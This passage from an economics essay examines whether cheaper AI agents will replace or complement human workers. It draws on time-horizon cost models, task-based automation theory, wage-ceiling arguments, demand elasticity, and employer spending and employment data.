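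Computing time for experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR attributes this high share partly to its setup, which gave the agents continuous access to expensive chips.

A wider review of such measures, also by METR (2026), quotes McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gain mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". This fits the NanoGPT result and explains why frontier bills can rise while the hourly cost doesn't, since more of the spending goes on tasks that earlier models couldn't do.

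### If an agent can fail at any moment

Long tasks could still become unaffordable if agents fail too often. In an earlier analysis, Ord suggested that success declines with task length as if the agent had a constant chance of failing in each stretch of work. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length T is

P = 2^(−T/h)

It succeeds at a quarter of the tasks of length 2h and a sixteenth of those of length 4h. Let k be the AI's cost for each hour of human work it attempts and w the person's hourly cost. An attempt costs kT, and with independent retries the agent needs 2^(T/h) attempts on average. The person costs wT, so the cost ratio, including failures but not checking, is

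(k/w) × 2^(T/h)

The ratio reaches 1 at

T = h log₂(w/k)

When k is 3 percent of w, AI and human costs are equal for tasks about five times as long as the horizon. Making AI ten times cheaper raises that length by h log₂ 10, or 3.3 horizons, whatever the starting price. Doubling the horizon doubles the length, which adds more in this case. At the current pace, that doubling takes 3.6 months, while a tenfold price cut takes eleven months even with prices falling thirteenfold a year.

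A calculation posted online in February 2026 used this model to support the claim that cheaper inference could not make long projects affordable. It assumed a five-hour horizon, an engineer who costs $150 an hour and an agent that costs $17.60 per hour of human work. With these figures, the formula makes the agent and the engineer equally expensive on a 15.5-hour task. With some review time and a higher cost per step on long tasks, the break-even point was between 12 and 16 hours. Beyond that, the agent's cost rose steeply, to $243,000 for a 40-hour task and $124 million for an 80-hour task, compared with $6,000 and $12,000 for the engineer. Splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts lowered the agent's cost from 4.3 times the engineer's to between one and two times, though many projects don't divide so neatly.

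The author concluded that multi-week projects would need a horizon of at least 40 hours, and doubted that AI would reach this soon without a breakthrough. Nine months later, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. At the same hourly costs, that moves parity to 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

The model makes several doubtful assumptions: every failure costs the full price, a half-finished result is worth nothing, and retries are independent. The assumption about retries matters less than it seems for the point of parity, because an employer who tries once and then hands the task to a person also saves money only if P is greater than k/w, but the savings on shorter tasks are much smaller.

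The assumption of a constant failure rate is a bigger problem. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A constant rate would predict 44 minutes at 80 percent. The gap was larger in METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, which were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, compared with a predicted 4.7 hours. Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, and their success seems to decline more gradually as tasks get longer.

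Fithian (2026) provides similar evidence in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AIs without assuming any fixed relation to human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, whereas a constant failure rate per minute of human time implies fifteen times the exposure to failure on the longer tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's curve assumes.

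What cheaper AI can do depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The table shows the longest task worth giving to an agent with GPT-5's horizon. The first column uses the constant rate, and the second uses a METR-style curve that passes through both of GPT-5's horizons. An attempt costs 3 percent of the person's pay, or 0.3 percent after a tenfold price cut.

| Case | Constant failure rate | METR-type curve |
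|---|---|---|
| No checking | 12 hours | 160 hours |
| No checking, tenfold price cut | 19 hours | 2,800 hours |
| Checking costs 10 percent of pay | 6.7 hours | 24 hours |
| Checking at 10 percent, tenfold price cut | 7.5 hours | 33 hours |

The 2,800-hour figure, more than a year of full-time work for an agent with a two-hour horizon, is not credible because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks METR used to fit it. But the comparison shows that the claim that price cuts are nearly useless for long tasks depends on an assumption with weak support in the data. Under either curve, cheaper inference adds much less once someone has to check each attempt.

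The evidence now favors the reply over Ord on well-specified software tasks, where more capable agents have not cost more per hour of human work replaced. This is less certain at 27 hours, because the reply's data cover horizons from minutes to hours. At $120 an hour, a 27-hour task costs $3,240 in human labor. If the 3 percent ratio still applied, a successful run would cost about $97, the same as paying an engineer to check it for 49 minutes.

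## When does cheaper AI replace workers, and when does it raise their pay?

An employer will probably give a task to an AI that does it for 3 percent of what a person costs, but the person won't necessarily end up worse off. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries while average wages have risen. Economists explain both facts with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews this research and describes two opposing effects. Automation lowers costs, which makes the economy more productive, but it also leaves the displaced workers with fewer tasks to do.

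### One report, three tasks

Suppose a consultant prepares a report for a client. Gathering the material takes four hours, drafting takes three, and discussing the result takes three. At $74 an hour, the report costs $740. An AI can gather the material for $40 and write the draft for $300, including the cost of failures and checking, but it can't replace the consultant in the discussion. The employer uses the AI to gather the material, because the consultant would cost $296, but keeps the consultant on the drafting, which costs $222. The report now costs $484.

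If the AI's price then falls by 30 percent, a draft costs $210 and the employer gives that task to the AI too. The employer saves only $12 by switching, while the consultant loses three hours of paid work. Further price cuts make the report cheaper without displacing anyone, as long as the discussion needs a person.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same point about the whole economy. When machines improve gradually, firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do (by at least 3 percentage points a year at a given task, they estimate). AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person may therefore be worse for workers as a group than much cheaper AI, because it displaces just as many people but saves very little.

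The consultant's remaining task can also become more valuable. If clients would still pay $740 for the report and the AI's share costs $238, the three hours of discussion are worth up to $502, or $167 an hour. The consultant will earn that much only if few others can do that work. If many can, competition pushes the pay back toward $74 an hour and the clients get the saving.

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, found evidence in job advertisements that demand rises for the skills that remain after automation. After automating, employers asked for more of the detailed skills that largely determine pay. But sometimes automation leaves workers with the easy part of the job. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two groups that lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and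 their numbers fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took expertise, so the job became easier to get and paid less.

### A ceiling on pay

Once AI can do everything in a job, there is no remaining task to gain in value, and the cost of the AI limits what a person can earn. Suppose a unit of compute, such as one chip, rents for r dollars an hour, and that a units running for an hour do what a person does in an hour. An employer can then get that hour of work for r × a, so the most that any cost-minimizing employer will pay a person is

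w = r × a

If a unit costs $3 and a tenth of a unit can replace a worker, the ceiling on that worker's wage is 30 cents an hour, regardless of their education or living costs. Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning in the 1990s to software copies of human brains.

Better algorithms lower a, and cheaper chips lower r. If AI can do a job unaided, the most that job can pay therefore falls as fast as the price of AI at that level of performance, which has recently fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

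Few jobs fit that description yet, because someone usually has to check the results. In the earlier example, a task that takes a person about three and a quarter hours costs $72 with an AI, counting failures and checks. An employer will therefore pay a person at most $22 an hour for it. Making inference ten times cheaper lowers that maximum only to $19 an hour.

That calculation assumes that the checkers go on earning $74 an hour while their colleagues' pay collapses. If everyone in the occupation can check the work, the checkers' pay will fall too. Let h be the hours a person needs for the task, t the hours a check takes, c the cost of inference per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The ceiling is the wage at which both methods cost the same:

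wh = (c + wt) / p, which gives w = c / (ph − t)

With c at $6, p at one half, h at 3.25 and t at 0.41, the ceiling on pay is about $4.90 an hour. The ceiling is now proportional to the price of inference, so a tenfold price cut lowers it to 49 cents. The need for checking keeps pay up only if the checkers have a skill that other workers lack, or if a check takes so long (t at least as large as ph) that the AI saves no labor.

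### The best other use of a chip

Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better than they do. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialize in what they do best relative to their own alternatives. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. Compute is limited in the same way, since a chip used for one job can't do another at the same time.

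In Smith's example, a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour of medical appointments or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI would produce five times as much.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on a wage. Suppose that in an hour, a unit of compute can either earn $1,000 designing chips or produce 20 sets of accounts. Each set then costs $50 in forgone design work, so an accountant who finishes one an hour can earn up to $50 an hour. If added compute lowers the value of its best alternative use to $20 an hour, the accountant can earn at most $1 an hour.

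These figures are examples of the wage ceiling, with a equal to one twentieth and r equal to $1,000 and then $20. Comparative advantage gives a reason to expect r to stay high, but it doesn't refute the ceiling. Whether r stays high depends on how scarce compute remains.

Smith argues that the opportunity cost of a chip keeps rising however many chips there are, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society spends more on the most valuable things AI can do. But high returns on chips also give investors a reason to build more of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) analyzes a case in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks and compute is scarce. Compute earns very high returns at first and attracts all new investment, until its return falls to that of any other capital.

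If manufacturers could expand freely, the rent on a chip would approach the cost of making and running it. At the earlier figure of $1.14 an hour for a chip that runs constantly, the wage ceiling for a job that needs a tenth of a chip would be about 11 cents an hour. Smith doubts that manufacturers can expand so freely, noting that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. That rising cost is a real obstacle, but the computing power a dollar buys still grew for decades.

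High rents for chips are also harder to sustain if AI capability is capped. If AI never surpasses the best human chip designers, a chip's most valuable use is work that people already do, and each additional copy of the AI makes that work less scarce.

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he clarified that the argument works only if something limits AI but not people, such as a restriction on data centers. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost the competition with cars for urban land and their owners' time. People and AI likewise compete for energy, so Smith favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land people need. Two replies to this kind of argument, *On comparative advantage and AGI* and *Why I'm worried about job loss*, stress that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

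Which jobs people would keep matters to the argument from cheap labor. On Smith's account, compute goes to its most valuable uses and people do the rest. Running a large company is a very valuable use, so AI could be making most of the important decisions (premise 4) even if everybody has work and hairdressers charge $300 for a haircut.

### If AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh's main model describes the economy as a large set of tasks that differ in complexity. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs some of each. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and in those tasks one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor.

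Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. If all the capital goes to those tasks and all the labor to the others, each machine task gets K/Φ and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ). Labor earns more than capital if it is the scarcer of the two, which is the case when

Φ < K / (K + L)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, a unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital until machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, too few tasks remain that only people can do, so some people do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labor earns only as much as a unit of capital.

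Wages can fall suddenly near this point. With the same ratio of capital to labor and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise almost sevenfold as automation spreads and peak when machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, to where they would have been without automation.

More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to saving. In a version of the model where some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters imply that wages grow forever if automation removes less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if it removes more.

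They also simulate economies in which machines eventually do everything. If that takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five, they collapse after about three. But premise 1 covers only most cognitive work, so another simulation fits the argument from cheap labor better, one in which AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years while a long tail of tasks remains for people. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

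*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches the wage ceiling from different assumptions. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, that AI can do all work given enough compute, and that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a fixed amount above zero. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, but only at wages below the cost of automating it.

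Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for people. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country can end up producing both goods, so its costs set their relative price. AI corresponds to the large country in Restrepo's model. Restrepo lists decision-making and national security among the likely bottlenecks, and both are central to premise 4.

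Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what it did before. If the group earned less than the value of that output in the wider economy, the move would raise total output. But an efficient economy already produces as much as it can, so the group must earn at least what it would produce in the zone.

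This is compatible with a ceiling of 30 cents because prices would fall too. An accountant earning 30 cents an hour could still hire a tutor at the same rate. But the accountant might not be able to afford food or housing, because these need land and energy that AI companies also want. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, since the zone without AI would have to compete for them. He expects the damage to be limited, in part because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

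The path to that end state depends on the price of AI. If compute is the bottleneck, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the bottleneck, employers adopt AI as soon as it can do a task, and pay for a skill drops abruptly once AI can do the last task that requires it. The second path is more likely if AI is very cheap.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, focuses on the other scarce resources. Suppose output Y depends on labor L, capital K, land W and the level of technology A:

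Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

The exponents are illustrative. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is 0.6 × Y/L. If AI multiplies the effective workforce by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that. In the short run, wages depend largely on whether AI workers multiply faster than factories and railroads. Barnett argues that in the long run, innovation has to slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce.

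An economy with only human workers has a floor under wages, because when people can't afford to eat, the workforce shrinks until pay recovers. If AI can replace people in every task, that floor becomes the cost of running an AI. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These probabilities are guesses rather than model results, and they also allow for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers.

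People could avoid poverty even if their wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. Someone with no savings would depend on the government or charity.

| Model | Compute and capital | Tasks reserved for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
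| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Capital grows through saving and can do any task | None | Fall to the return on capital |
| Korinek and Suh, rapid but partial automation | Capital takes years to catch up | A long tail | Collapse, then recover |
| Restrepo | Compute grows without limit, and nothing else but labor is scarce | Perhaps some supplementary work | Capped by the cost of compute, but no lower in total than before AI |
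| Barnett | AI may multiply faster than other capital, and land and energy are limited | None, apart from exceptions made by law or preference | May fall below subsistence |

Except in the case of partial automation, these results require AI to do physical work as well as cognitive work. None of them requires AI to be more intelligent than people.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti examine what happens if AI takes over only some of the work. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that the scarcest ones hold back total output however plentiful the others become. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

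(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. They assume that cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP, and automating all of it in this way would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP.

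The same kind of model that estimates output can also estimate pay. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of GDP, and there are equal numbers of cognitive and other workers. Now suppose AI takes over all the cognitive work for free. The table shows what happens when σ is 0.3.

| After AI takes over cognitive work | Output | Pay of each person in work |
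|---|---|---|
| The displaced workers find no other work | Up 19 percent | Up 78 percent |
| They all move into the remaining jobs | Up 48 percent | Down 63 percent |
| They all move, and capital doubles | Up 138 percent | Up 78 percent |

The electricians and nurses in the top row are paid very well because their work has become the bottleneck, while half the workforce earns nothing. In the middle row, former lawyers and programmers compete for those jobs, with no more buildings and equipment than before. The economy produces more, but the income of capital owners rises by far more than total output does. The bottom row shows why Korinek and Suh emphasize saving so much. Real displaced workers would presumably fall between these cases, since retraining takes years and some people never manage it.

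This argument holds even if AI is very cheap, because it assumes that cognitive work is free. But it implies a limit on economic growth, not on the replacement of people in cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay with people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Of these, only the negotiation involves much control over an institution.

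Weak links also slow growth. In one of their simulations, machines eventually do every task, but if automation speeds up only as past patterns suggest, incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent above the earlier trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links might delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

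### Quality that multiplies

One badly done part of a project can ruin the rest. Economists call production with this risk O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this idea in *O-Ring Automation* to study what workers do with the time that automation saves them.

Suppose a project has five tasks. A person spends two hours on each and does each one 80 percent as well as possible. The qualities multiply, so the project achieves 33 percent of its potential value. If an AI takes over three of the tasks at the same quality, the person has five hours for each of the other two and might reach 95 percent on those. The project then achieves 46 percent, and the person's work has become more valuable, although the AI is no better at its tasks than the person was. If the AI reaches only 70 percent on its three tasks,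 the project achieves 31 percent, so the employer would do better without the AI even if it were free.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may have to automate several at once or none at all. Workers' income can rise as long as some tasks remain for them. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the risk task by task, so they overstate how many workers AI will displace.

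This protection depends on the quality of AI's work, so improvements in quality can remove it but a fall in price can't. Under premise 1, AI does most cognitive tasks about as well as humans, so the protection would cover only projects that include at least one of the remaining tasks.

Some of those exceptions may go to AI anyway. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps and allow AI to do several adjacent ones without interruption. Handoffs take effort to coordinate, so a firm may give the AI a step that a person would do better if it comes between two steps the AI already does. Comparative advantage can therefore fail to predict who does a step, even when compute is scarce.

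### Cheaper products, more customers

Whether lower prices lead to hiring or layoffs depends on how many more customers they attract. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even workers who become more productive and better paid may face mass layoffs if customers don't buy much more of what they make.

In the consultant's case, AI reduces the human work in a report from ten hours to three, so clients would have to buy 3.3 times as many reports to keep the same number of consultants busy. If the AI's part of the work costs $238, the price of a report falls from $740 to $460. For sales to grow enough, each 1 percent cut in price would have to raise them by about 2.5 percent, and demand for most products probably doesn't respond that strongly.

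If the AI's share became free, the price would fall to $222. Clients could then buy 3.3 times as many reports for the same total spending, so each 1 percent price cut would need to raise sales by only 1 percent. Very low AI prices therefore strengthen the demand argument, provided that the job still includes something only a person can do. Otherwise, chips would do all the extra work and consultants would gain nothing from the higher sales.

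Demand also depends on what people earn. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the whole saving, but when those workers spend less, other firms lose most of the sales. Each firm can therefore have a reason to automate more than is good for firms as a group.

### Priests, judges and therapists

Customers may also prefer a service because a person provides it. If a session with a human therapist costs $200 and one with an AI costs $20, choosing the human costs an extra $180. If the AI's price falls to 20 cents, the extra cost rises only to $199.80. A client willing to pay the first premium will probably pay the second, so this kind of preference can persist through almost any fall in the price of AI.

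Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the abilities of a team of the world's best experts and was available at any hour. This objection is weaker if AI capability is capped at the level of the best humans, because the AI would still be available at any hour but would be no better than the best human therapist.

The same applies to what Korinek and Suh call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society may choose to keep for people even when machines could do them. These jobs could eventually disappear, they argue, if AI judges became so much fairer than human ones that keeping the humans would be hard to defend, or if robots became so convincing that people could no longer tell them from humans. On their account, either would require AI with abilities well above human level. Barnett also expects people to distrust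 AI with government and management decisions in the short term, which would preserve some human jobs until people come to trust it.

A law can keep people in their jobs however cheap AI becomes, but the country gives up more output as automation becomes more useful. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth. In the simulation, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses very little output at first, but eventually it loses almost everything that full automation would have let it produce.

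## What have employers done as AI became cheaper?

Employers have spent more on AI as token prices have fallen, often more than they planned. Cawley (2026) reports in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that over half of businesses face significantly higher AI costs than they expected. In October, Capelouto (2026) wrote in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* that the debate had moved from whether AI works to whether companies can keep paying for it.

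### Cheaper answers, larger bills

An employer's AI bill is the number of tasks its staff give to AI, times the tokens each task uses, times the price of a token. The bill grows unless the price falls faster than total token use rises.

A given level of performance has become 5 to 13 times cheaper each year, but customers get the whole saving only if they stay at that level, and many switched to better models instead. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the marketplace OpenRouter. The average price customers paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the median token's model rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a capability index. Even so, nine out of ten tokens in December came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the top score was above 0.7.

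Agents use more tokens per task. In the earlier example of a research report, working in thirty steps multiplied the input fifteenfold. The research firm Gartner expects AI companies to pay nearly 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025 to run a model with a trillion weights (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*). Gartner still expects businesses' bills to rise, because agents use so many tokens and providers will keep part of the saving. Some sellers of AI software have already raised their prices by 20 to 37 percent in a year, according to *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* (Rogelberg, 2026).

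Some employers also rewarded AI use for its own sake. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Uber ranked its teams in a similar way, used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May. Fortune (2026) reported that by September, companies were steering staff from frontier models to cheaper ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

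### A research team's compute bill

In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, told the news site Axios (*AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026) that compute for his team cost far more than its employees. Many outlets repeated the remark as evidence that AI is more expensive than people.

Catanzaro's team does research on advanced models, and training and testing models takes far more compute than asking a finished model to draft a contract. Most companies use AI for tasks like customer support, payroll and marketing, as *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) points out, and their bills are very different from NVIDIA's. Catanzaro was also comparing two parts of one budget, not two ways of doing the same work. NVIDIA couldn't save money by replacing the chips with more researchers, because people can't train a model by hand.

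The other evidence in these articles is also weak. An exhausted budget, like Uber's, shows only that a company used more AI than it had forecast. Rogelberg also cites the 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues, which is about computer vision rather than language models.

Spending records are better evidence of what employers have done. Ramp (2026), a company that manages corporate cards and bills, calculated how much its customers spend on AI per employee. The table compares its figures with the cost of an average US professional. At $73.94 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that cost is about $12,300 a month.

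| Firms, by AI spending per employee | AI spending per employee per month | Share of a professional's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | 0.1 percent |
| Top 10 percent | $611 | 5 percent |
| Top 1 percent | $7,450 | 60 percent |

The median firm's AI spending would buy less than ten minutes of a professional's time. Even in the top 1 percent of firms, AI costs less than half of an engineer's typical salary, according to Ramp. TechInformed reports that Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses and include spending on rented chips. Some of the biggest spenders may therefore be developing AI themselves, as NVIDIA is. Fortune reported in September that the top group's spending was about $7,200 and was tapering off.

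### How much more do customers use when the price falls?

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity has a constant value e, cutting the price by a factor of F multiplies use by F^e and total spending by

F^(e − 1)

Suppose the price falls tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, use roughly triples and spending falls by 68 percent. With an elasticity of 1, use rises tenfold and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 32-fold and spending more than triples. The last case is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource because it has become cheaper to use.

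Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand using open models that several companies sell on OpenRouter at different prices. They got 1.11 when they compared sellers of the same model on the same day, and 1.08 with a looser comparison. At 1.11, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by 29 percent. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could easily be below 1, in which case a price cut would lower spending.

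These estimates also count customers who only switch to a cheaper seller of the same model, which OpenRouter's software sometimes does automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so Demirer and colleagues doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. They don't rule out an increase in the long run, because firms may take years to find uses for cheaper AI.

A sale in 2026 shows the same difficulty. From late July to mid-August, customers on OpenRouter could buy OpenAI's Terra at about 60 percent off and its Luna at about 90 percent off, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for OpenAI's Sol, which stayed at full price. These figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, so OpenAI's customers would have spent more on both models despite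 the lower prices. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's rivals. Total use of rival models still rose slightly, so some of the extra use was probably new, though the data don't show how much.

If the price elasticity of demand across the whole market is below 1, falling prices alone would have reduced AI bills in the short run. In that case, bills rose more because models improved and agents could do work that earlier models couldn't.

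### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how much it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This method gave an estimated gain of 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues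 think those methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the company set no limits on AI spending and was unusually keen on the technology, so most firms would probably see a smaller gain.

Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold, even as the price of a given level of AI performance fell. Some of that rise came from AI taking over work that people had been doing. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI, compared with very few before the order to double output.

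If a developer costs as much as the average US professional, $856 adds 7 percent to the monthly cost. That is cheap for 46 percent more pull requests, if the extra ones are worth as much as the rest. The company doesn't seem to have used the gain to cut its engineering staff. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies the number of people submitting code grew by about half.

AI did replace human labor in reviewing. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that people commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Human checking accounts for most of the cost of many AI results, and this company reduced that cost by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but reversals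 don't reflect defects that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. New features and bug fixes made up a larger share of pull requests than before, but He and colleagues had no measure of how much the added code accomplished. Employers who count pull requests may therefore overestimate what they get for their money.

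### Work once handed to a colleague

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common office tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7 percent.

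This is substitution as premise 3 describes it, but the survey doesn't measure how much of it has happened. It counts someone who used to ask a colleague for one chart a month the same as someone who stopped hiring a contractor. The colleague may have moved on to other work, and Epoch AI warns that AI taking over a task doesn't mean a worker has lost a job.

Most AI use was more limited. Designing software was the task AI had taken over most often, but only 10 percent of the workers who did it said AI handled all or nearly all of it. Respondents saved time on 53 percent of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work and on 37 percent of those where it did part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

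Survey respondents used 66 percent of AI output with minor edits or none. That could mean the output was good or that they weren't checking it closely, and the survey doesn't show which.

### Fewer jobs for the youngest workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with.

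They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

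The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hadn't adjusted in the same way, so there is no visible sign yet of cheap AI limiting wages, as it could in theory.

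SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young people for AI-exposed work in the US and Britain.

### Interest rates, education and over-hiring

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the decline in young people's jobs on interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and then did the same for other possible causes. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

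| Allowing for | Gap in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which has kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for education, however, halves the gap, and the interval around the adjusted estimate includes both no effect of AI and an effect as large as the original estimate.

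Education may also be part of how AI affects jobs, because AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. Controlling for education could therefore remove a real effect of AI. In support of this view, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

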